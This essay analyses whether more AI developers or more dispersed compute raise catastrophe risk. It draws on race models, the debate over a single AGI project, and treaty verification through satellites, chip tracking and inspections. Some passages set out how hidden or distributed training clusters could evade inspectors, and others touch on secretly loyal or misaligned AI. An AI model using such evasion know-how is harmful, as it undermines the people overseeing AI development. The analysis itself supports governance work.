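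Stopping AI development would also become harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that spreading AI systems that can help with AI research raises the risk of losing control, because more groups could do frontier development and would have to agree to any pause. If costs fell threefold a year, governments would have about six years after the first dangerous AGI to reach an agreement before companies with $10 million to spend could build their own. If costs fell 60-fold a year, governments would have about 20 months.

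## Do more competing groups take more risk?

The groups in the unilateralist's curse all want the same outcome, and one of them does harm only by misjudging the danger. Competing groups may judge the danger correctly and still cut back on safety, because taking more care could slow them down and lose them the race. The LessWrong commenter imagined this kind of race between settlements. In the main formal models of such races, the danger usually grows with the number of competitors.

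### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is given a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

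The range μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners on safety. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, that rarely changes who wins, but if μ is 0.5, it could let the weakest team overtake the strongest.

A team receives 1 if it wins with a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins with a safe AI. The *enmity* e is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

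In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams have the same safety level, and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth es to it, so it gains εes/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The teams have no reason to change their safety level once the gain equals the cost, at s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is then

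1 − μ/(en)

if μ is less than en, and zero otherwise.

The number of teams affects only the downside of cutting corners. With two teams, each team wins half the time, so its precautions matter half the time. With five teams, they matter only a fifth of the time, but lowering them improves the team's chance of winning by as much as it does with two. The table shows the resulting risk when μ is 1.

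| Teams | Risk at e = 1 | Risk at e = 0.5 | Risk at e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 50% |

For a given μ, the risk depends only on the product of the enmity between teams, e, and the number of teams, n. Ten teams with an enmity of 0.2 are as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1, so making rivals trust each other can reduce the risk as much as removing some of them.

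This model doesn't include the number of people. A new team gets its capability from the same range as the others, so adding a team presumably adds people too. Dividing the same people into more teams could be riskier than adding new teams. If μ were proportional to team size, splitting the staff of two teams among five would lower μ from 1 to 0.4. At an enmity of 1, the risk would then rise from 50% to 92%, compared with 80% if μ stayed at 1.

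### When extra teams make the race safer

The result can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Strong teams can then be careful and still have a good chance of winning, while weak ones cut corners to have any chance. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, and the most capable team always wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out a third case, in which every team knows every capability. The leader then needs a lead just large enough to make the second team give up, so its safety level depends on the gap between the two teams' capabilities. Their formulas give these risks when e is 0.5.

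| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 4 | Five teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

In the middle row, going from two teams to five raises the risk when μ is 1 but lowers it slightly when μ is 4. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only teams with low capability take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to have low capability than the best of two.

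This is right, but competition also raises the capability below which teams cut corners. When μ is 4, two teams cut corners only if their capability is below 1.5, and the better of the two falls below that 14% of the time. Five teams feel more pressure and cut corners below 3, and the best of them falls below that 24% of the time. So the winner of the larger race is more likely to take some risk. But when it cuts corners, its capability is usually close to the threshold, and its average chance of causing a disaster is 1 in 6, compared with 1 in 3 in the smaller race.

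The exception is narrow. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8, where the risk is only about 5% with either number of teams. Wherever the model gives a high risk, the risk is higher with five teams than with two.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closest to testing the effect of fragmentation on its own. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

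A much cruder model of a race shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 researchers are split equally among n competing firms, and each firm divides its researchers between speed and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the researchers working on speed, and the chance that its AI is safe is its number of safety researchers divided by 1,000. A firm gains only if it wins with a safe AI. Each firm then does best by putting (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its researchers on speed.

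| Firms | Staff per firm | Working on speed, all firms | Safety researchers at each firm | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 333 | 333 | 67% |
| 5 | 200 | 444 | 111 | 89% |
| 10 | 100 | 474 | 53 | 95% |

The headcount is the same in each row, so the strict headcount claim fails here. Most of the rise in risk comes from dividing the safety researchers among firms that don't share their work, so that the winner benefits from only a few of them, rather than from the shift towards speed. If a firm's safety depended on the share of its staff working on safety rather than the number, the firms would make the same choices, and the risk would rise only from 33% to 44% and then 47%. Rival firms that published all their safety research might therefore avoid much of the harm, though each might then be tempted to leave that research to the others.

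Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm when the number of firms is below a critical market size. Firms still race above that size, even though the expected value is negative.

A company can rationally want to be the one that builds AGI even if it would prefer that nobody did, because a catastrophe would hurt it whoever caused it. Suppose the company values winning with a safe AGI at 100, a catastrophe at −200, and either a rival's safe AGI or a world without AGI at 0. If whoever wins has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, winning is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, and losing is worth 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 200, or −80. Both are worse for the company than a world without AGI, but if somebody is going to build it, the company would rather win. Dziuda gives the same explanation in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the public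 policy school where she teaches.

The company faces the same expected loss of 80 from a catastrophe whether it stays in the race or quits, so the loss cancels out of its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between the United States and China, finds the same cancellation and argues that it holds with more than two competitors. The cancellation depends on the company believing that its withdrawal would leave the danger unchanged. If it thought quitting would slow the whole race, it would have a reason to quit. It would have even more reason to stay if it thought its rivals were more careless.

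Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical market size, extra resources let each firm do more safety work and can make AGI safer, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. If those resources are researchers, whether a larger headcount raises or lowers the risk could depend on how many firms there are.

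It also means that restricting computing power could backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and giving the remaining ones enough support to work on both speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris, adding a competitor is better in the model in one case, when the newcomer is a government project that puts safety before speed, because its private rivals might respond by being more careful.

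### How much faster rivals might go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect for the period from when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, each company, or lab, decides how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable, while 5% always goes to safety. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. If none happens, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

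| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan assumes that, at any given pace, the industry's total hazard is the same however many labs there are. The rise from 53% to 81% therefore comes entirely from labs going faster, rather than from the added labs themselves. In a second version, where each lab brings its own fixed hazard, labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises with each added lab, up to five.

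Labs race in this model for two reasons. When one of three labs slows down, it reduces only its own third of the industry's danger but bears the full loss from its own delay. It also lets the others get ahead. A rule that slows all the labs equally removes both reasons, since it reduces the whole danger and leaves each lab's chance of winning the prize unchanged. Under such a rule, it makes no difference whether there are two labs or five, so the risk from racing depends on how many groups set their own pace.

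The percentages deserve little weight. Gan took the 75% for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the value of a head start so that three labs would spend half their compute on capability research. If the risk starts at 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a drop of 21 points rather than 69. The ideal rule also requires labs to stop capability research almost completely for years. If the rule could delay labs by at most 12 months, the risk in the main scenario would fall only from 75% to 47%.

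One lab acting alone achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their capability research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution. But Gan finds that rivals respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up if the prize is small compared with what each lab would be worth without it.

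Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI and chip companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and outside audits. Because the accord sets no limit on speed, the labs in the model race as before. If the audits led every lab to use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond by raising the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 75%.

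AI companies' statements about themselves are consistent with these models. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. By September, executives and researchers were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Executives might say such things even if competition had little effect on them, because blaming competition gives them an excuse for not slowing down alone.

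### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capabilities tends to make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that this depends on how much luck is involved. In the earlier model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let two states compete and give the weaker one some chance. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

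exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52.5% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99.3% chance when m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety gains much more.

Learning about a rival's capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, because the leader is comfortable and the other has little hope, but they cut their precautions drastically if they discover they are level. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so in most races it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

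They give the atomic bomb as an example of the harm ignorance can do. The United States hurried partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. During the project, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he urged the government to allow time for more calculations and tests.

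Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. A monopolist would stop earliest. Two firms that immediately see each other's decisions go at least as far, but they do stop, because each knows that the other will notice and follow. If they learn of each other's decisions after a long enough delay, both may continue until disaster is certain. The same can happen if each suspects that the other will never stop.

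So a second competitor doesn't have to be very dangerous if each firm can quickly confirm what the other is doing. But Fudenberg and Koh find that faster news can also give each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

### Should there be just one project?

If more competitors mean more risk, the obvious remedy is to merge them. People have argued since OpenAI's early days that competition adds risk. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that DeepMind had once had a comfortable lead and time to check its work. The post argued that OpenAI, by becoming a close competitor, made DeepMind more dangerous than it had been before, however dangerous that was. OpenAI recognised the problem in its charter. As *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes, the company promised to stop competing with,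 and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first.

Miles Brundage goes further in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He argues that the leading AI efforts should merge into one secure and transparent project, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory.

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Davidson and Hadshar examine in detail whether Western AGI projects should merge and conclude, with a lot of uncertainty, that they should not. They accept that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies. But they think regulation could also reduce some of that racing, and that competition can encourage safety, since companies scrutinise each other's systems and want to look more responsible than their rivals. Teams inside one large project might also race each other.

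Pooling American compute in a single project might lengthen the American lead over China and leave time to slow down later. But it might also prompt China to merge its own projects and speed up, while a larger bureaucracy slowed the American project.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how a merger could change the risk. Suppose four American companies and one Chinese project compete, with μ at 1 and no information about capabilities. If enmity is 1 both before and after the four companies merge, the merger cuts the number of competitors from five to two and the risk from 80% to 50%. But rival companies may dislike each other's success much less than rival governments do, so two hostile states can be riskier than five companies that mostly want to make money. If the merger raises average enmity from 0.4 to 1, the risk stays at 50%, and if average enmity starts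 at 0.3 instead, the risk rises from 33% to 50%.

A merged project would still have to choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating by giving less attention to the risks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries facing this choice. If being first is valuable enough, both accelerate, even when they would be better off slowing down together.

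Davidson and Hadshar object to a single project mainly because of the power it would have. It would hold far more resources than any one company does now, and fewer outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing. Its leaders could more easily make the AI secretly loyal to themselves, or use it to seize control of the government. The project could have checks and balances, but its leaders might ignore them once they had enough power. *AI centralization and the One Ring* also suggests that having several projects could remove much of this worry.

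How someone weighs this probably depends on how likely they think a misaligned AI is. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field would put it. Someone who thought it was 50% could accept their whole analysis of power and still want one careful project.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours a project shared by several countries. Compared with private companies under regulation, such a project could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment, but it would concentrate power and might innovate less.

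Regulation might limit racing without concentrating power. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post argued that rules strict enough to decide who may train which models amount to centralisation. Davidson disagreed, because several companies under one rule would still be separate centres of power. Gan's results partly support him. Under a common rule on speed, several labs race no more than one would, and none of them gains control of the others' systems. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, but so would limits on a single project's power.

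### One bad project or one good one

The same commenter argued that having more projects is dangerous even without a race. In this argument, building an AGI is like drawing from an urn that contains both safe and unsafe AIs, and more projects mean more draws. Attacking is easier than defending, so one unsafe AI may be enough to destroy humanity, and having drawn a safe one three months earlier wouldn't help much.

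Davidson replied that one good project might save everyone by finding and sharing a way to align AI, producing convincing evidence that ordinary training is dangerous, or showing that a careful company can still make money. The commenter doubted that companies would give competitors valuable secrets.

Davidson compared one project that has a 40% chance of solving alignment with five projects, two of which solve it. With five projects that each had an independent 40% chance, the risk would fall from 60% to 8% if one success were enough to protect everyone, but rise to 99% if one failure were enough to ruin everything. Davidson guessed that one good project helps more than one bad project hurts now and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons.

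In a later comment on the post, a participant who had become more worried about races still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six. This seems sensible because a second project removes the monopoly, while each further project adds less protection against abuse of power and still adds a competitor.

### Stealing the result

More projects also give thieves more targets. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gets the system without building it and may become another competitor.

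The commenter who proposed the urn gave an example with made-up numbers. Suppose hackers have a 50% chance of breaking into a single central project. Three separate projects might each attract less effort, which could lower the chance to 33% each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. For three projects to be no more vulnerable than one, each would need to keep the chance of a break-in below about 21%.

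If one flaw in shared software let hackers into all three, the total risk would be closer to 33% than to 70%, and three projects would be safer than one. A single project could also provoke earlier and more serious attacks, as Davidson and Hadshar point out, though it would have more money and government help to resist them.

They also distinguish weaknesses that grow with the number of projects, such as separate security systems, from those that grow with total size, such as the number of people and buildings. In the discussion, a reply to one reader compares three companies of 100 people each with a single merged project that grows to 1,000 people in order to beat China. If each person independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one of them would do so would rise from 26% to 63%.

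### Where the offices are

Apart from this mention of buildings, none of these arguments involves geography. The race models include teams, resources and rivalry, but not sites or distances. If ten companies in ten cities merged under one board, the number of teams would fall from 10 to 1 even if no researcher moved.

Distance could affect a race indirectly, by changing what rivals know about each other. Companies that share a building may find it easier to judge each other's progress, because their staff talk and change jobs. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with five teams, μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk rises from 4% to 27% when the teams know each other's capabilities instead of only their own. With μ at 1, it falls from 72% to 67%. Being close together would help if it let each company see quickly that another had stopped, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model a long delay in seeing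 this can keep both firms racing until disaster.

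## Does geographic spread make AI development harder to supervise?

A rule about AI development achieves little unless somebody can check that developers obey it, and the checking has to happen in particular places. This is the strongest argument that the number of places matters separately from the number of people. Suppose governments ban training runs above a certain size. Inspectors would only have to watch one data centre if it held all the chips that could carry out such a run. If the same chips were spread across 20 data centres, inspectors would have to visit 20 sites and compare 20 sets of records, even though no more people or companies were building AI.

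Getting permission to inspect is a bigger problem than travelling between sites. When all 20 data centres are in one country, a single government can order their owners to let inspectors in. When each is in a different country, 20 governments have to cooperate, and if one refuses, the data centre in its country goes uninspected. The table assumes that each government has a 95% chance of cooperating, whatever the others do.

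| Arrangement | Sites to inspect | Governments that must cooperate | Chance that all of them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| Twenty sites in one country | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| One site in each of 20 countries | 20 | 20 | 36% |

The 95% figure is made up, and governments don't really decide independently, since powerful countries can pressure weaker ones. But extra sites mainly add to inspectors' work, while extra governments can refuse them access, and paying for more inspections is much easier than getting a government's permission.

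Inspectors in other fields already cover many sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, and the US keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the research institute MIRI. At two inspectors per site, the 96 large AI data centres that Epoch AI lists in a public database would need fewer than 200 inspectors.

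### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The US and Chinese governments could therefore open roughly four fifths of the world's AI compute to inspection if they wanted to.

The compute is also at fairly few sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites in its database held an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026. By 3 December, Epoch AI had raised the estimate to 46%, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%.

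Epoch measures compute in *H100-equivalents*. One unit is the speed of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the most compute of any site, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. A Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has roughly 78,000, or 7% of that.

These counts depend on how a site is defined. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an operator or hardware owner and are close together, usually within 10 km. An inspector who had to search every building would count more sites.

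Knowing where a data centre is doesn't reveal which AI developer is using it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but they rent much of it out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute were using less than half of the world's total then. It also reports that Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1 from a competitor, xAI. An inspector there would find xAI's chips training or running Anthropic's models.

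### Finding a data centre from above

Large data centres are hard to hide because they produce so much heat. Epoch AI usually learns of one from a news report, a company announcement or an existing database, then looks for it in satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Local permits provide some further detail. Diesel generators pollute the air, so the owner normally needs a permit that lists their number and power.

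A data centre's cooling fans show roughly how much computing goes on inside. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and calculated from the size of the fans that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. This almost exactly matched the cooling capacity in a permit. But for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the same method gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch had mistaken another kind of cooling equipment for cooling towers.

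Epoch acknowledges that it misses some sites. Many data centres below 100 MW get no press coverage, and together they could hold a lot of compute. Amazon's standard design is easy to miss because it has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's chips. The database is missing half of the world's compute, but that half isn't secret. Epoch mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and it hasn't yet added many others. An intelligence agency with its own satellites and informants should be able to find more than a research group that relies mainly on public sources.

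Researchers are harder to spot than data centers, which have visible features such as cooling towers. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 named contributors to six recent AI models, and from this they estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Governments could keep track of that many people, at least while they work for well-known companies. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions more have some technical knowledge of AI. Any of them can change jobs or work from home and take what they know with them. Most proposals for supervising AI development therefore start with the chips.

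### What a treaty would inspect

The MIRI draft would halt progress towards *superintelligence*, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations, slightly less than developers used for some of the leading models of 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

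To enforce these limits, countries would have to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would be affected. Countries would have 120 days to find and register their clusters and would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

The draft treaty also bars a country from keeping its chips in so many places that monitoring them all becomes infeasible, and the treaty's technical body could order the country to move them into fewer facilities. The treaty might also require that inspectors be able to reach every cluster from an international airport within 12 hours.

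A site at the 16-chip limit is far too small to see from space. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. The table extends this calculation to larger sites and shows Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard each would be to find.

| H100s at the site | Difficulty of finding it | Time to complete a banned run |
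|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Starting to become difficult | 4 months |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 2 years |

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) similarly think that satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A site just under that size could finish a banned run in little more than a day, so a treaty that relied on satellites would leave room for serious cheating.

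Governments can also find smaller sites in their own countries by making owners report their chips, going through sales records, questioning the technicians who build data centres and sending the police to suspicious addresses. But these methods only work if the government wants to find the chips. If it is hiding them, foreign inspectors have to rely on satellites, spies and informants.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, including the MIRI draft, and divided enforcement into three tasks: preventing cheating at monitored sites, making sure new chips go only to those sites, and finding the chips that already exist elsewhere. They expect the first two tasks to remain feasible even if dangerous AI comes to need much less compute. The search for hidden chips would fail first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings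 to check. They cite Epoch's figures for 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million could be traced to specific companies. Another 1.12 million were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. If only 100,000 of these chips were hidden, they could fill ten sites of 10,000 chips or 6,250 clusters of 16.

Inspectors could avoid much of this searching by tracking chips from the factory, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend over hunting for secret data centres in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Almost all advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, and the machines that print their finest features come from one company, ASML. Only three companies make the fast memory the chips need. Inspectors could therefore watch a few factories and record where each new chip goes, however many data centres there are. They would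 still need to do a one-time search for chips that companies had bought before the agreement.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers the inspections possible with existing technology, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Cameras could do some of the monitoring between visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video as less reliable than a visit but less invasive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that inspectors would also have to check declared buildings for undeclared rooms.

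### Research that needs very few chips

A limit on large clusters doesn't stop people from inventing better methods on small ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study that found about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

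If better methods kept cutting the number of chips needed to a third each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 16 in about six years. Someone could then build the system in an office, even if the treaty was working as planned at every declared site.

The MIRI draft therefore also bans some research, including work on more efficient training and on training methods designed to avoid monitored sites. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in companies that could easily break the rules. Scher lists 28 measures of this kind and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find secret projects. He suggests copying an American programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out research and cover only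 agreements that control hardware.

The less compute dangerous research needs, the more supervisors have to monitor people instead of buildings. This supports the view that risk depends on how many people build AI, because 5,000 researchers are easier to supervise than 50,000, wherever they live.

Researchers still need large sites to test promising ideas from small experiments. Scher also proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs at monitored sites and look for methods that nobody had published before the ban. A secret team could still develop a new method on eight chips, but using it on a large declared cluster would risk exposure, so the team would need a large hidden cluster instead.

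### Training one model at many sites

Developers can also link small sites to do the work of a large one. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results after every step. This requires extremely fast connections, which is one reason companies put so many chips on one campus. A method called DiLoCo reduces this traffic. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for, say, 100 steps. The groups then combine their changes into a shared copy and continue training from it.

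Google has extended the method so that no group of chips has to wait for the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that the resulting models do about as well as normally trained ones. It also describes a simulated system of 2.4 million chips in which each chip fails about once a year. The system spent 40% of its time on useful work when run as a single unit and 80% when split into eight groups. The real experiments used only thousands of chips, but the simulation suggests that companies will have an ordinary commercial reason to divide up their training, so inspectors couldn't treat it as a sign of cheating.

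Training suffers more over ordinary internet connections. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested small models on single chips with the kind of connection a household might have. The table shows how much of the time the chips were working and the resulting model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text (lower is better).

| Steps between exchanges | Time spent working at 100 megabits per second | Time spent working at 200 megabits per second | Perplexity |
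|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 53% | 18.65 |
| 500 | 74% | 85% | 22.67 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 92% | 28.17 |

When connections are slow, less frequent exchanges keep the chips busier but produce a worse model. The paper also describes changes to the method that ease this trade-off.

People have already trained fairly large models this way. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained over the internet by participants who didn't need anyone's permission to join. It was the largest run of its kind when the report came out in March. Participants compressed the updates they sent to each other more than 146-fold. Each had eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together are about as fast as 18 H100s, so each would have been just over the MIRI draft's limit. A similar project with slightly smaller clusters could have stayed under the limit at every site.

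The draft covers this case by counting chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, wherever they are. That makes the arrangement illegal but no easier to detect. If a government hid 100 clusters of 16 H100s each, the chips would cost about $50 million. Even if slow connections left them working only 36% of the time, they could finish a run of 10^24 calculations in about 20 days.

Hiding chips in 100 places gives inspectors 100 chances to find one. Each site needs someone to install the equipment, and any of those people could talk. If each site had an independent 2% chance of discovery, inspectors would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. To keep the total risk below 50%, the government would have to keep the risk at each site below 0.7%. Dispersion therefore makes each site harder to find, but not necessarily the whole project, if one discovery leads inspectors to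 the rest. A government that trusted its secret services might prefer a single site of 1,600 chips inside a military base.

### Smuggled chips

Chip smuggling suggests that governments struggle to keep track of AI chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which is about a third of China's AI compute and enough to fill 66 sites of the size at which satellites may start to miss them.

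China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. This supports the argument that extra jurisdictions make supervision harder, because a chip that passes through a third country leaves the reach of the government that restricted it. The comparison also shows that investigators can notice that many chips are missing without knowing where any of them went.

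Developers can rent chips in another country, which puts the chips in one jurisdiction and the people who control the work in another. American rules generally allow Chinese customers to do this, and Epoch AI excludes such rentals from its smuggling estimate. Inspectors at the site could see what the machines were doing, but the local government might have no power over the customer.

### Models that anyone can download

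Site-based supervision works worst for *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. Even a company with one campus, in a country that inspects it every day, can publish a model's weights. The model is then available in every country within hours, and nobody can recall the copies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities this way creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse.

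In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting security flaws. AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from an earlier estimate of 6 to 10 months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

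The delay gives defenders time to fix the flaws that the closed models find, but open-weight models are already capable of real harm. Epoch had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model used these fixes to build working attacks that needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 each.

The largest models still need expensive servers, but in 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a home computer matched the leading ones within a year. If such a model were unfriendly, inspecting data centres would do little to contain it. In its draft, MIRI accepts that governments can't stop people from using models that are already public, but it would limit further training of them to 10^23 calculations, which 16 H100 chips could complete in about ten weeks.

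The number of places where a model runs then depends on whether one group decided to publish it, and hardly at all on how its developers' offices are spread out. The number of groups that can make that decision therefore matters again.

### A site that inspectors can't enter

Concentrating AI development in one place makes inspection easy only if the authority in charge lets inspectors in. The public might know about a huge data centre on a military base, and satellites might show how much power it uses, but that wouldn't show whether its chips were running an old chatbot or training a superintelligence. Twenty commercial data centres in countries that allow inspections would be easier to supervise.

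The MIRI draft doesn't solve this problem. A country that suspected cheating could ask for a *challenge inspection*, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But everyone on the treaty's executive council would have to agree to the request, and the council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also allows less physical access to sensitive sites.

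A stronger right to inspect may not help if governments are reluctant to use it. As Scher notes, the international treaty on chemical weapons lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, and the host can't refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

The draft would also cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country. If one country had 100 suspicious sites, inspectors could visit only 20 of them a year. If the same sites were spread evenly over five countries, inspectors could visit all 100. This is a side effect of how MIRI wrote the rule, but it shows that spreading sites across more countries doesn't always reduce inspection.

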